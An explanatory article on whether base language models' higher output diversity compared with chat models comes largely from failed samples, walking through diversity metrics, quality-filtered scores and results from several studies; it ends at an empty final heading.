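# Are Base Language Models Really More Diverse, or Are Their Failed Samples Counted as Variety?

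## What does it mean to say a base model is more diverse than a chat model?

A base model is a large language model trained only to continue text. Its developers adjust its weights on a very large corpus, much of it from the web, until it is good at predicting the next token (a word or a piece of a word). A chat model is a base model that has been trained further, in a stage researchers call post-training, to be an assistant that answers requests. If both models get the same prompt twenty times, the base model's outputs will usually differ more from one another than the chat model's. But many of the base model's outputs are off-topic, broken or bad, and the usual diversity scores rise whenever outputs differ, whatever the reason. This complicates the common conclusion that post-training reduces a model's diversity.

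When a base model is given a Reddit post with "Summarise this post in one sentence:" above it, the network computes a probability for every token that could come next. The software picks one token at random according to those probabilities, appends it to the text and repeats. A summary is one plausible continuation, but so are the next post in the thread, a row of comments or another similar instruction, because web documents contain all of these and nothing in pretraining marks the prompt as a request.

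### What post-training adds

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) usually comes first. Developers train the base model on example prompts paired with good answers, using the same next-token objective as before. *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity* (Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues, 2023) used about 120,000 Reddit posts with summaries to build a summariser.

Preference tuning follows, and it works from judgements of outputs. In the older recipe, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), annotators look at two outputs for the same prompt and pick the better one. Developers then train a reward model on these choices (some 64,000 comparisons in the Kirk study), which is a second network that turns a prompt and an output into a single number. Finally a reinforcement learning algorithm, most often Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), shifts the SFT model towards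 outputs with high numbers. In the Kirk study the quantity to maximise was

$$R(x,y) = RM(x,y) - \beta\, KL\big(\pi_{RL}(y|x)\,\|\,\pi_{SFT}(y|x)\big)$$

where $x$ is the prompt, $y$ the output and $RM$ the reward model's number. The $KL$ term grows as the new model's probabilities move away from those of the SFT model, and $\beta$, here 0.05, sets how much that costs. The penalty matters for diversity. Without it, the best policy is to put all probability on the single highest-scoring output, an argument that Shypula, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content*, repeat from earlier work. So there was a theoretical reason to expect narrowing, and also a reason to hope that the penalty would hold it off.

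Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) trains directly on pairs of a preferred and a rejected answer, without a separate reward model. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) is a reinforcement learning method like PPO, but it scores each sampled answer against other answers to the same prompt. Developers often combine it with rewards that a program can check, such as whether a sum is right. Shypula and colleagues group DPO, PPO and GRPO together as preference tuning. A "tuned model" is any model that has gone through SFT, preference tuning or both, so the term can hide which stage caused a change.

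### Drawing the samples

Two settings control how much chance enters when the software picks a token. The network gives each candidate token a raw number $z_i$, and the software converts these into probabilities:

$$p_i = \frac{\exp(z_i/T)}{\sum_j \exp(z_j/T)}$$

$T$ is the temperature. At $T=1$ the probabilities are the ones the model learned. If two tokens have probabilities of 80% and 20% at $T=1$, they have about 94% and 6% at $T=0.5$, and about 67% and 33% at $T=2$. With the other setting, top-p or nucleus sampling, the software samples only from the smallest set of most likely tokens whose combined probability reaches $p$.

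A diversity experiment fixes these settings, draws $K$ outputs for each of $N$ prompts and scores the sets. Kirk and colleagues drew 16 outputs for each of 500 prompts at temperature 1. Shypula and colleagues drew 32 programs for each of 108 programming tasks. In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, a newer study of the Olmo 3 models, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) drew 16 outputs at temperature 0.6 and top-p 0.95, although the recommended temperature for the Olmo 3 base model is 1. Any figure for a base model's lead therefore applies to particular settings, which are worth checking.

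The $N$ prompts allow two quite different measurements. Write $O_i$ for the $K$ outputs to prompt $i$, $y_i$ for a single output to prompt $i$, and $D$ for any diversity score. Then

$$\text{per-prompt} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} D(O_i), \qquad \text{across-prompt} = D(\{y_1,\dots,y_N\})$$

A model's replies can vary across repeated samples from one prompt or across different prompts. A model with one fixed but distinct answer to every question would have no diversity per prompt but high diversity across prompts. A model that drew every reply from the same fifty jokes would look varied on any one prompt but repeat itself over a large test set. *Measuring and Improving Semantic Diversity of Dialogue Generation* (2022) notes that a chatbot's variety on each test item does not guarantee variety over the whole test. The claim about base models concerns repeated sampling on one prompt, so the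 per-prompt measurement is the relevant one.

### Four raw scores

Raw diversity is how much a set of samples for one prompt varies, regardless of quality. Four ways of scoring it are common in the literature.

The oldest looks at words. An n-gram is a run of $n$ consecutive tokens, and the distinct n-gram score divides the number of different n-grams in the set by the total number. "The cat sat" and "the cat ran" contain six words, four of them different, so for $n=1$ the score is 0.67. The plain ratio punishes long texts, because words inevitably recur. Liu, Sabour and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking and Refining the Distinct Metric*, therefore divide by the number of different tokens one would expect from random draws, and call the result expectation-adjusted distinct n-grams (EAD):

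$$EAD = \frac{U}{V\left[1-\left(\frac{V-1}{V}\right)^{C}\right]}$$

Here $U$ is the number of different n-grams, $C$ is the total number of n-grams and $V$ is the vocabulary size. With a toy vocabulary of ten words, the two cat sentences score $4/4.69 = 0.85$. A set twice as long, with twelve words, six of them distinct, drops to 0.50 on the plain ratio but scores 0.84 on the adjusted one.

Embedding distance tries to get at meaning. A neural encoder such as Sentence-BERT turns each output into a vector $e_i$, and the score is one minus the average cosine similarity over all pairs:

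$$D = 1 - \frac{2}{K(K-1)}\sum_{i<j}\cos(e_i,e_j)$$

Three outputs with pairwise similarities of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.3 average 0.7 and so score 0.3.

Natural language inference (NLI) is the task of deciding whether one sentence entails another, contradicts it or does neither. Stasaski and Hearst (2022), in *Semantic Diversity in Dialogue with Natural Language Inference*, run an NLI classifier on every ordered pair of outputs and add up the verdicts, with +1 for a contradiction, 0 for neutral and −1 for an entailment. Their example is a set of three replies to a conversation about hand-me-down clothes. Three replies make six ordered pairs; two came out as contradictions, three as neutral and one as an entailment, for a score of 1. (Karouzos and colleagues use a rescaled version in which 0 means that all the outputs entail each other, 1 means neutral, and anything above 1 means they contradict each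 other on balance.)

The Vendi Score, which Friedman and Dieng (2022), in *The Vendi Score*, borrowed from the way ecologists count species, estimates how many really different items a set contains. Put the pairwise similarities of $n$ outputs into a matrix, divide by $n$, and take the eigenvalues $\lambda_i$. These add up to one, so they behave like shares of a population, and

$$VS = \exp\Big(-\sum_{i=1}^{n}\lambda_i\log\lambda_i\Big)$$

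The Vendi Score is 1 for two identical outputs and 2 for two wholly dissimilar ones. If their similarity is 0.5, the normalized similarity matrix has eigenvalues 0.75 and 0.25, and the score is about 1.75. For 16 samples, the score ranges from 1 to 16. It is useful because it can be read as a count, so doubling the number of equally common, unrelated kinds of output doubles the score. Friedman and Dieng say it should be used alongside a measure of quality, since it depends only on the samples and a similarity function.

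These scores do not measure the same thing. In *Evaluating the Evaluation of Diversity in Natural Language Generation* (2020), Tevet and Berant had crowd workers write sets of responses whose wording always varied but whose content varied only in some sets. N-gram scores were poor at telling the two kinds of set apart. Stasaski and Hearst compared rank correlations on these sets and on machine-written replies, where a setting such as temperature controlled the variety. On the machine-written replies, the correlation with that setting was 0.89 for distinct n-grams and 0.80 for Sentence-BERT distance. On the human-written sets, where the test was whether the content varied, those figures fell to 0.34 and 0.59, while the best version of the NLI score reached 0.62, close to the human raters' 0.63.

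Two diversity scores can rank the same two models in opposite orders, so "more diverse" means little unless one knows which score was used. On story prompts, Karouzos and colleagues report that EAD rose from 0.23 for the Olmo 3 base model to 0.80 for its final reasoning model, while embedding distance fell from 0.54 to 0.20. Post-training more than tripled diversity on the first score and reduced it by well over half on the second.

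### Where the claim came from

People noticed the effect before anyone measured it carefully. Kirk and colleagues trace the speculation to a 2022 post by the writer janus, and mention a few earlier studies that had found a drop in particular settings with self-BLEU, a measure of word overlap between outputs. *Attributing Mode Collapse in the fine-tuning of Large Language Models*, a 2024 workshop paper, still calls the lower diversity of instruction-tuned models a "well-known anecdotal observation". ("Mode collapse" is an older term for image generators that turn out only a few kinds of picture.)

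The Kirk study provided the first systematic evidence for the claim. It compared two summarisers built from the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA base model, one trained with SFT and one with PPO, on EAD, Sentence-BERT distance and NLI diversity. For a given prompt, the PPO model's summaries varied much less than the SFT model's on EAD and Sentence-BERT distance, but there was no meaningful difference in NLI diversity. Across prompts, the gap between the two models was small. The same trends held for a second model family, OPT, at several sizes.

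Raising the KL penalty, which should keep the PPO model closer to the more varied SFT model it started from, lowered per-prompt diversity further. The team also used the reward model to pick the best of 16 SFT samples. The chosen samples were as diverse across prompts as plain SFT samples, or more so, on EAD and Sentence-BERT distance, so the reward model alone cannot explain the drop in across-prompt diversity. Initial experiments on general instruction following found no meaningful differences in diversity. The team suspects that the scores suit short outputs and that the greater length of RLHF outputs confounded the comparison.

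The diversity comparison is between the SFT and PPO models, and does not include samples from the raw LLaMA model on the same posts. Every summary in the per-prompt comparison came from a model already trained on example summaries, so the study measures the diversity lost through PPO after SFT, but not how a base model compares with either. Karouzos and colleagues nevertheless cite the study as showing that tuned models give more uniform summaries than their *base* counterparts, which it did not test. GPT-4, acting as judge, also rated the PPO summaries above the SFT ones, so part of the SFT model's extra variety may have been weaker summaries, and none of the three scores would show this.

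Guo, Shang and Clavel, in *Benchmarking Linguistic Diversity of Large Language Models*, report a different effect of preference tuning from Kirk's and attribute the difference to the choice of tasks. They also measured only across-prompt diversity, where Kirk found a small effect, so the two results may conflict less than they seem to.

The claim lost most of these conditions as it spread. *RLHF Deciphered* (2024), a survey, lists low entropy, meaning probability concentrated on a few likely outputs, as a characteristic of RLHF models. The essayist Gwern's page *Generative AI mode collapse* describes a severe loss of diversity or creativity as a side effect of preference learning, with no condition on the quality of the lost outputs.

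### What would survive the removal of failures

Suppose a base model, asked 16 times to summarise a post, gives six summaries, four new Reddit posts, three strings of comments and three unfinished fragments, while a chat model gives 16 very similar summaries. Any diversity score computed on all the outputs is likely to put the base model far ahead. How much of that lead would remain if we counted only the outputs that pass a quality filter, meaning a rule, judge or threshold that decides which outputs are acceptable?

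Saying that a base model is more diverse than a chat model may mean almost nothing. Shypula and colleagues, using scores that give no credit to bad outputs, argue that the base model's lead in diversity consists largely of failures. In their view, a tuned model that succeeds nearly every time produces at least as many different usable outputs from the same number of samples, even if its successes are more alike.

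Most of the base model's lead in diversity could instead survive a filter that removes failed samples. Post-training may also narrow the range of good outputs, so that the model settles on one tone, one kind of plot or one side of an argument, while the base model's successes vary more widely. Gwern's complaints that outputs start to sound alike and that some models resist writing unrhymed poems fit this view. The variety that survived the filter would then be the part that people miss.

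The answer may also depend on the task. A program has to run, so much of the variety in a base model's code may be error, whereas a story can be good in many different ways. Karouzos and colleagues separated the loss of wrong outputs from narrowing among correct ones in Olmo 3, and found that the proportions varied widely across benchmarks.

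## How can a failed sample count as variety?

Raw diversity scores such as distinct n-grams, embedding distance, the NLI score and the Vendi Score compare outputs only with one another, not with the prompt. An output that ignores the request, as many base model outputs do, therefore counts as one more output that differs from the rest.

### Six failures on one story prompt

The table shows six ways a base model can fail on the prompt "Write a short story about a lighthouse keeper who finds a message in a bottle," with an invented example of each. The last three columns show which way each score would probably move if one such output replaced a good story in a set of 16 rather similar ones. These directions follow from the formulas, not from an experiment. The NLI column uses the rescaled score, on which 1 is neutral.

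| Failure | Invented example | Distinct n-grams | Embedding distance | NLI score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continues the prompt | "Entries must be under 800 words and reach us by 14 March." | up | up | towards 1 |
| Drifts off topic | "The keeper pulled the cork. Most lighthouses on this coast are now guesthouses, with rooms from £90." | up | up | towards 1 |
| Invents further questions | "…and he wept. Question 2: What does the bottle stand for? Question 3: Who wrote the message?" | down if the questions share a template | up a little | towards 1 |
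| Breaks the format | "The Bottle. Fiction, 212 pp. Paperback £7.99. Add to basket." | up | up | towards 1 |
| Repeats itself | "He read the message. He read the message again. He read the message again." | down | little change | little change |
| Stops early | "The keeper saw the bottle and" | up | up a little | down if the other stories entail the fragment |

Off-topic text has the largest effect on embedding distance, and a few samples are enough to raise it substantially. If 16 competent stories all have a pairwise similarity of 0.8, their embedding distance is 0.20 and their Vendi Score is 2.7. Suppose four of them are replaced with unrelated scraps of web text, each with a similarity of 0.1 to everything else. Of the 120 pairs, 66 still join two stories and 54 involve a scrap, so the average similarity drops to about 0.49. Embedding distance rises to 0.52 and the Vendi Score to 4.9.

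Karouzos and colleagues measured a gap of this size between the Olmo 3 base and tuned models on story prompts, with embedding distances of 0.54 and about 0.20. They also measured Vendi Scores of 6.9 and roughly 2.6. With these invented similarities, a failure rate of one in four would produce nearly all of the gap in embedding distance and about half of the gap in Vendi Score. This calculation does not estimate how often Olmo's stories failed, but it shows how few failures could produce an embedding-distance gap this large.

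Failed samples can count as variety even if they are identical. If the four scraps were copies of the same copyright notice, the embedding distance would still be 0.47, because 48 pairs would each contain a story and a notice.

Repetition, by contrast, lowers measured diversity, at least on n-gram scores. The looping example in the table has 14 words, five of them different, for a ratio of 0.36. The sentence that breaks off has six words, five of them different, for a ratio of 0.83. It would also score higher than most finished stories, because the plain ratio tends to fall as text gets longer.

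The expectation adjustment in EAD should remove this effect of length, but with a realistic vocabulary it removes very little. Karouzos and colleagues take $V$ from the model's tokenizer, and a modern tokenizer may have 100,000 tokens. Sixteen stories of 500 tokens make 8,000 tokens, and the formula gives an expected count of about 7,690 distinct ones, so the adjustment raises the plain ratio by only 4%. A base model that runs on past the end of its story will still score lower, and one that stops after a sentence will score higher.

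This may be why base models can score higher than tuned models on one diversity measure and lower on another. On the creative-writing prompts of Shypula and colleagues, the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 base model, given no examples in its prompt, scored 96.4 out of 100 on EAD and 69.7 on story dissimilarity, as rated by an LLM judge. Tulu 3, which was tuned from that model with PPO, scored 99.1 and 24.8. The Olmo 3 base model also had a much lower EAD on story prompts than its tuned counterpart. Loops and run-on text from the base models would produce this pattern, but so would a richer vocabulary in the tuned models. Karouzos and colleagues report that output length does not explain how their models rank on diversity.

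### Contradictions that are only mistakes

A failed sample's effect on the NLI score is the hardest to predict. A web page about guesthouses neither entails nor contradicts a story about a bottle, so the pair counts as neutral and moves the score towards 1. This raises the score if the good stories mostly restate one another, and lowers it if they contradict one another, for example because the keeper is a widower in one and a boy of nineteen in another. On story prompts, the post-trained Olmo 3 models scored between 1.02 and 1.15, so unrelated text would, if anything, lower their NLI diversity.

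The method of comparing long outputs can also make a flaw count as variety. NLI classifiers are trained on single sentences, so Karouzos and colleagues pair the sentences of two outputs by position. A stray page title at the top of an otherwise good story shifts every later sentence by one place, so the sentences no longer line up.

Incoherent or wrong text can also register as contradiction, and the Olmo 3 study contains a fairly clear example. The team suppressed the reasoning that the Think version of the model normally writes out before it answers. Accuracy fell by 18% on GSM8K, a set of school maths word problems, and by 28% on a set of algebra problems. The embedding distance between final answers did not change, but the NLI score rose from 0.70 to 0.87 on the word problems and from 0.73 to 0.91 on the algebra. The team concludes that the model was generating a wider range of wrong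 answers rather than a wider range of correct methods. That fits how the two scores work, since two worked solutions that end in different numbers contradict each other even when their wording is nearly the same.

The ambiguity is worse for questions with no right or wrong answer. On PRISM, a collection of prompts about values and contested topics, the Think model's outputs contradicted one another on balance. Karouzos and colleagues say they cannot tell whether this reflects a real plurality of views or mere incoherence.

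### The temperature sweep

The problem is easier to see in programs, because a computer can check whether they run. Shypula and colleagues wrote prompts that described a function's input, such as a list of tuples of four real numbers, and left open what the function should compute. They counted a program as valid if it ran on every test input without an error and returned something each time. They then varied the sampling temperature for three Llama 3.1 models, including a base model, and measured the embedding distance between the programs with CodeBERTScore, a neural model for comparing code.

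The base model scored as the most diverse of the three on embedding distance, although an extremely low proportion of its programs were valid. The encoder was the most obvious possible cause, so the researchers repeated the sweep with embeddings from CodeLlama-7B-Instruct, a language model specialised in code. The base model's programs again scored as consistently more diverse than those of its instruction-tuned relatives, and far more of them were invalid.

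The third attempt replaced the embeddings with an LLM judge. The team used ICE-Score, a method of prompting a language model to assess code, to have GPT-4o mini rate how similar pairs of programs were. Like the lexical score, the judge's diversity scores mostly rose and fell with temperature and did not seem to reflect quality. Two programs that crash for different reasons really are dissimilar, and a prompt that asks only about similarity does not tell the judge to penalize the crashes.

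Raising the temperature exposes this weakness. It makes unlikely tokens more common, which adds variety, but a single wrong token can stop a program from running. Variety and failure therefore rise together, and a raw score counts both. The team's own score, which gives credit only for valid programs, is lower when the temperature is too high or too low.

Two details of the set-up affect how much we can conclude from the base model's failure rate. Language models often surround a program with prose, and Shypula and colleagues found it especially hard to extract programs from the text of pretrained models. They built a tool that pulls out the requested function along with any helper functions and imports. If the tool missed a working program in the middle of a long, messy output, that program would count as a failure. Some of the base model's invalid samples may therefore be failures of format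 rather than programming. The prompt also affects how often a base model fails.

The raw score for structural variety already excludes some of the worst failures. To calculate it, the team compares the programs' syntax trees, the nested structures that Python builds when it parses code. A program with a syntax error has no tree, so the score leaves it out. Two scores for the same 32 samples may therefore cover different subsets of them.

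### Testing the scores against people

Researchers had reason to distrust automatic diversity scores before anyone used them to compare base and chat models. In *Evaluating the Evaluation of Diversity in Natural Language Generation*, Tevet and Berant proposed a general test for these scores. The tester produces sets of responses at different levels of some factor that ought to control diversity, then checks how well a score's ranking of the sets matches those levels.

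Tevet and Berant first varied temperature, from 0.2 to 1.2, on three tasks: ending a short story, replying to a Reddit comment and completing a three-word opening. For the last task they used GPT-2 large with no further training, which makes it a base model in the present sense. The distinct n-grams metric had a rank correlation with temperature of 0.76 on story endings and 0.91 on three-word openings, compared with 0.69 and 0.79 for human diversity ratings of the sets. Tevet and Berant took the metric's higher correlations as a hint that temperature mostly changes the surface of the text. Those correlations don't show that the metric measures diversity well.

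One of their examples also shows how failed samples can raise a diversity score. In the story, a man smells burning, sees a fire next door and calls the authorities. At a temperature of 0.25, four of the five endings are "It was a fire." At 1.1, the set includes "They co-worker matter how bad the fire was" and "It turned out to be a mechanic." The ratio of distinct words to all words is 0.35 in the first set and 0.63 in the second. Much of the rise comes from endings that are garbled or don't fit the story.

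In Tevet and Berant's second test, human raters were better than every automatic score at telling varied content from rephrasing in the crowd-written sets. On story endings, the correlations were 0.85 for human raters, 0.77 for Sentence-BERT distance and 0.57 for distinct n-grams. On the three-word openings, they were 0.78, 0.68 and 0.33. Tevet and Berant also assembled 3,000 harder sets, chosen so that counting distinct n-grams did not help identify varied content. On the replies in these sets, the correlation was 0.7 for human raters and 0.6 for the best neural score.

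This second test is better, but people wrote all of the responses and were trying to give sensible answers. The test can therefore show whether a score separates different ideas from paraphrases of one idea, but not whether it separates different ideas from failures. This matters for base models because a score could do well on the test and still rise with every off-topic sample.

In a pilot by Tevet and Berant, graduate students gave low diversity ratings to sets of responses that were varied but poor. Tevet and Berant treated this as a bias. In the main study, they had workers rate the quality of one response first, then told them to ignore quality when judging diversity. That was a reasonable way to isolate diversity, but the instructions were meant to remove a quality filter that the students had applied without being asked.

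Tevet and Berant list relevance as one kind of content diversity, and illustrate it with "I'm fine" and "Did you watch the game last night?" as replies to "How are you today?" By that definition, an irrelevant sample adds variety, and a score that rises when one appears is working correctly. Shypula and colleagues complain that diversity without quality has limited practical value, but their complaint is as much about what "diversity" should mean as about how accurately any score measures it.

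A later study, *Evaluating the Evaluation of Diversity in Commonsense Generation* (2025), also separates diversity from quality. In its task, models write plausible sentences about everyday situations. Researchers usually measure quality by comparing the outputs with sentences that people wrote, and diversity by comparing the outputs with each other, so a model can score well on diversity because it scores badly on quality. The study found that diversity scores based on content consistently outperformed those based on form, such as self-BLEU, and recommends content-based scores for future work. That agrees with the earlier result, but this study judged the scores against LLM ratings. GPT-4o mini's similarity ratings closely followed temperature in the programming sweep, so agreement with an LLM is weaker support for a diversity score than agreement with human raters.

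## How can diversity be measured over acceptable outputs only?

Researchers who apply a quality filter can discard the outputs that fail it and measure how much the rest differ, or they can keep the failures in the total, so that each one lowers the score. These two methods can rank a base model and a chat model in opposite orders on the same samples.

### Counting programs that do different things

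Shypula and colleagues built their main score on programs, because a computer can check whether two programs do the same thing. They ran each program on a fixed list of inputs, at least ten for every problem, and recorded what it returned, including the type of each value. Two programs that return the same results on every input count as one, however different their code looks. If a model writes $K$ programs and the valid ones show $N$ different behaviours, its score is

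$$E = \frac{N}{K}$$

Suppose 20 of 32 programs crash and the other 12 show eight different behaviours. The score is 8/32, or 0.25. A crash can never add to $N$, and it uses up a sample that might have produced something new. Shypula and colleagues call this score effective semantic diversity. It measures the amount of distinct, acceptable content per sample drawn.

Judging programs by their behaviour means that two sorting functions with different algorithms count as one, because both return the same sorted list. A function that returns the integer 3 and one that returns the decimal 3.0 should count as two, because the record of each output includes its type. Two functions that differ only on untested inputs count as one. Validity is a low bar, since a function that ignores its input and always returns zero counts as valid because it runs without an error.

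The count only makes sense if the task allows different behaviours, as the prompts in this study do. HumanEval, a widely used set of programming problems, specifies what each function must compute. Every correct solution to one of its problems gives the same results on the tests, so $N$ is 1 whether a model gets one of 32 samples right or all 32. To measure diversity on tasks like these, researchers have to compare the code itself or its embeddings.

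### Why more samples give a lower score

Shypula and colleagues noticed that the same model tended to score lower when they scored a larger set of its outputs. The cause is simple: the model runs out of new things to write. Their appendix assumes that a model can produce only a finite number of different behaviours, say $M$. However many samples $n$ one draws, $N$ cannot exceed $M$, so

$$\frac{N}{n} \le \frac{M}{n}$$

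and the right-hand side shrinks to zero as $n$ grows. (The paper prints the inequality the other way round, but the argument needs an upper bound and works once one reverses it.)

$E$ falls steeply with $K$ at ordinary sample sizes. Suppose a model's programs are always valid and always show one of five equally likely behaviours. Ten samples will contain 4.5 of the five on average, for a score of 0.45. With 32 samples, all five will almost certainly appear, and the score is 0.16. With 100 samples it is 0.05. Two studies could report 0.45 and 0.16 for the same model, so values of $E$ are comparable only at the same $K$.

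Shypula and colleagues drew 32 programs per prompt throughout, so the main comparison is safe. The difficulty appears when they look at valid programs alone. A base model may have four valid programs on a prompt where a tuned model has 30, and dividing by the number of valid programs would make the smaller set look more diverse just because it is small. For this comparison they use an average over pairs:

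$$D_{\text{pair}} = \frac{2}{n(n-1)}\sum_{i<j} m_{ij}$$

Here $m_{ij}$ is 1 if programs $i$ and $j$ behave differently and 0 if they behave alike. The appendix proves that this average settles at a constant as $n$ grows. If a share $\pi_k$ of the programs shows behaviour $k$, two random draws match with probability $\sum_k \pi_k^2$, and the constant is

$$1 - \sum_k \pi_k^2$$

For the model with five equally likely behaviours, the expected value is 0.8 at every sample size of two or more, because each pair of independent draws has the same chance of differing.

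### Two models, ten samples each

The two scores can differ greatly. For example, model A produces four valid outputs, all different, and six failures. Model B produces nine valid outputs and one failure. Five of B's valid outputs share one meaning and the other four each have their own, for a total of five meanings.

B scores higher on distinct valid outputs per sample, with 5/10 against A's 4/10. A scores higher on pairwise distance among valid outputs. All six of A's pairs differ, so it scores 1.00. B's nine valid outputs make 36 pairs, and all but the ten within the group of five differ, so B scores 26/36, or 0.72.

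Writing $K_c$ for the number of acceptable outputs, one can split the count into two factors:

$$\frac{N}{K} = \frac{K_c}{K}\times\frac{N}{K_c}$$

A has a success rate of 0.4 and no duplicates, so it scores 0.4 × 1.0 = 0.40. B scores higher, at 0.9 × 0.56 ≈ 0.50, because its higher success rate more than makes up for its many duplicates. Shypula and colleagues found the same pattern in real programs. Preference-tuned models had more duplicates among their valid programs than SFT models did, but they produced more distinct valid programs in total.

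B's lead also depends on the number of samples, $K$. Suppose B can produce only its five meanings, while A keeps producing four new valid outputs in every ten samples. After 20 samples A has eight and B still has five, so the scores are 0.40 and 0.25. If preference tuning makes a model reliable but repetitive, that model will look best when $K$ is small. Shypula and colleagues raise a similar concern about their comparison of small and large models, and call for tests with more samples to see whether some classes of model run out of new programs sooner than others.

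### How a failure can still count as different

The pairwise score, as Shypula and colleagues print it, is flawed because it can rise when more programs fail. Their definition of $m_{ij}$ counts a valid program and an invalid one as fully different, but two invalid programs as the same. Ten copies of one valid program score 0. If five of the ten programs crash instead, 25 of the 45 pairs contain one valid program and one crash, so the score rises to 0.56, more than half the maximum, even though the model still produces only one distinct valid program.

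This doesn't matter where the team scores only valid programs, because there are then no pairs that mix valid and failed programs. It would matter if someone applied the paper's formula to all of a base model's outputs. Setting $m_{ij}$ to 0 whenever either program fails would fix the problem, and the team's formula for prose has the same effect.

### A weighted score for stories

Nobody can run a story to see if it works. For creative writing, Shypula and colleagues therefore had an LLM judge rate the quality of each output and the dissimilarity of each pair. If $q_i$ is the quality of output $i$ on a scale from 0 to 1, and $d_{ij}$ is the dissimilarity of outputs $i$ and $j$, the score is

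$$E_{\text{soft}} = \frac{2}{K(K-1)}\sum_{i<j} q_i\, q_j\, d_{ij}$$

Each output counts according to its quality, with no pass/fail cutoff. A dull but coherent story gets some weight, and a page of advertising gets almost none. A pair of outputs adds much to the diversity score only if both are good and they differ.

The results for three 8-billion-parameter models, out of 100 and with no examples in the prompt, show how the weighting works:

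| Model | Average quality | Average dissimilarity | Weighted score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 base | 32.2 | 69.7 | 9.9 |
| Tulu 3, SFT only | 58.6 | 60.2 | 19.8 |
| Tulu 3 after PPO | 90.7 | 24.8 | 19.0 |

By the raw rating, the base model's stories are almost three times as varied as those of the PPO model. After weighting, the PPO model scores nearly twice as high as the base model. The two Tulu models are almost level, although one writes mediocre stories that differ a good deal and the other writes good stories that resemble one another. Anyone choosing between them would want to know that, and the weighted score alone does not show it. (These are single runs. Over all their matched runs on creative writing, Shypula and colleagues report an advantage for preference tuning over SFT.)

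Multiplying the qualities of the two outputs in each pair also penalizes failures more heavily than counting distinct valid programs does. If a model's good outputs are all different but half its outputs fail, its count falls from 1 to 0.5, while its weighted score falls to about 0.25, because only about a quarter of the pairs contain two good outputs. In the ten-sample example, with quality set to 1 for a valid output and 0 for a failure, A scores 6/45 (0.13) and B scores 26/45 (0.58). B leads by more than four to one on this score but only narrowly on the count. The choice of formula therefore matters a great deal for base models, which fail most often.

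### Filtering first and measuring what is left

Karouzos and colleagues measure variety separately from the failure rate. They define $D_a$ as the embedding distance over all 16 outputs for a prompt, and $D_c$ as the same distance over only the correct outputs, when there are at least two. $V_a$ and $V_c$ are the corresponding Vendi Scores. In the invented lighthouse example, the twelve competent stories and four scraps of web text together have an embedding distance of 0.52, which corresponds to $D_a$. The twelve stories alone have a distance of 0.20, which corresponds to $D_c$. The difference is the variety that comes from errors.

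Comparing these scores between a base model and a tuned one divides the loss of diversity into two parts. Suppose $D_a$ drops from 0.40 to 0.15 and $D_c$ drops from 0.25 to 0.15. Then 0.10 of the total drop of 0.25 remains among the correct outputs, so 40% of the loss is a real narrowing and 60% comes from removing mistakes.

The method needs tasks with checkable answers, and the team uses six of its fifteen tasks. Correct answers to a maths problem all end in the same number, so $D_c$ measures differences in the explanations, not the number of behaviours. A model that words one method in five ways will have a higher $D_c$ than a model that words it in one way.

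Measuring only acceptable outputs complicates comparisons between models. If the base model gets fewer than two right answers on a prompt, it has no $D_c$ for that prompt. If the tuned model solved the same prompt 15 times, its average will include a hard problem that the base model's average leaves out, unless the researcher averages only over prompts where both models have a $D_c$. The number of acceptable outputs can also affect the comparison. Embedding distance does not inherently rise with the number of outputs, because it is an average over pairs, but a Vendi Score can never exceed that number. On the GSM8K word problems, the Olmo 3 base model gets about 8.5 of 16 answers right and the fully tuned models about 15, so $V_c$ has more room to rise for the tuned models, and a base model that leads on $V_c$ does so despite this disadvantage.

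In *Evaluating the Evaluation of Diversity in Commonsense Generation*, form-based scores, such as those using n-grams, agreed reliably with an LLM's diversity ratings on high-quality sentences but often failed on low-quality ones. Content-based scores, such as those using embeddings, held up on both. If that carries over to longer outputs, filtering out bad samples first makes the choice between n-grams and embeddings matter less. The LLM's ratings are a decent but imperfect reference, since they matched human judgements 80.6% of the time on the subset that the researchers checked.

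### Weighting the Vendi Score

Multiplying the Vendi Score by the average quality of the set gives a measure that is easy to compute and needs no threshold, but the Vendi Score itself still counts the failures as variety.

If every failure in the ten-sample example is unlike every other output, Model A's ten outputs are all different and its Vendi Score is 10. Multiplying by its success rate of 0.4 gives 4.0. Model B's Vendi Score is 4.5, and multiplying by its success rate of 0.9 also gives about 4.0. The two models therefore score about the same, although B has more distinct valid outputs.

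In a more extreme case, a model gives the same valid answer ten times and scores 1.0, as it should. If six of the ten outputs become unrelated failures, the Vendi Score rises to 5.7, and multiplying by the valid fraction, 0.4, gives 2.3. The weighted score has more than doubled, although the model still gives only one distinct valid answer.

Computing the Vendi Score on only the valid outputs, and then multiplying by the success rate, avoids this because failed outputs can't add to the score. Model A gets 4.0 × 0.4, or 1.6, and Model B gets 3.7 × 0.9, or 3.3.

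### Clusters and rewards

Outside programming, someone has to decide when two answers mean the same thing. NoveltyBench, a 2025 benchmark for variety, groups a model's answers to one prompt by meaning and counts the groups. Wang, Yang and colleagues (*Optimizing Diversity and Quality through Base-Aligned Model Collaboration*, 2026) followed its protocol on open-ended prompts from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots. They drew ten outputs per prompt from the Llama 3 8B base model and from its instruction-tuned version, and scored each output's quality with a reward model.

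The base model averaged 8.13 groups and a reward of 1.28, while the tuned model averaged 2.58 groups and a reward of 7.62. The group count is a raw score because a garbled answer forms its own group, so some of the base model's 8.13 groups probably contain nothing a user would want.

One way to combine the two numbers is to give an output its reward only if no earlier output in the set has the same meaning. If valid outputs earn 1 and failures earn 0, the average over all samples equals the distinct valid count divided by $K$. Graded rewards also allow partial credit. If the first output in each group of outputs with the same meaning is about as good as the rest, the total reward is roughly the number of groups times the average reward. That gives 10.4 for the base model and 19.7 for the tuned model, which is nearly twice as high.

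This lead depends on where the reward scale starts. A reward model learns from comparisons between outputs, which determine only the differences between rewards, so its zero point is arbitrary. Adding two points to every reward changes the totals to 26.7 for the base model and 24.8 for the tuned one, which reverses the ranking even though the quality gap between the outputs is unchanged. Any score that multiplies by a reward therefore needs a defensible zero, a level of quality at which an output is worth nothing to the user. Choosing that level amounts to choosing a quality filter.

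### Keeping two axes

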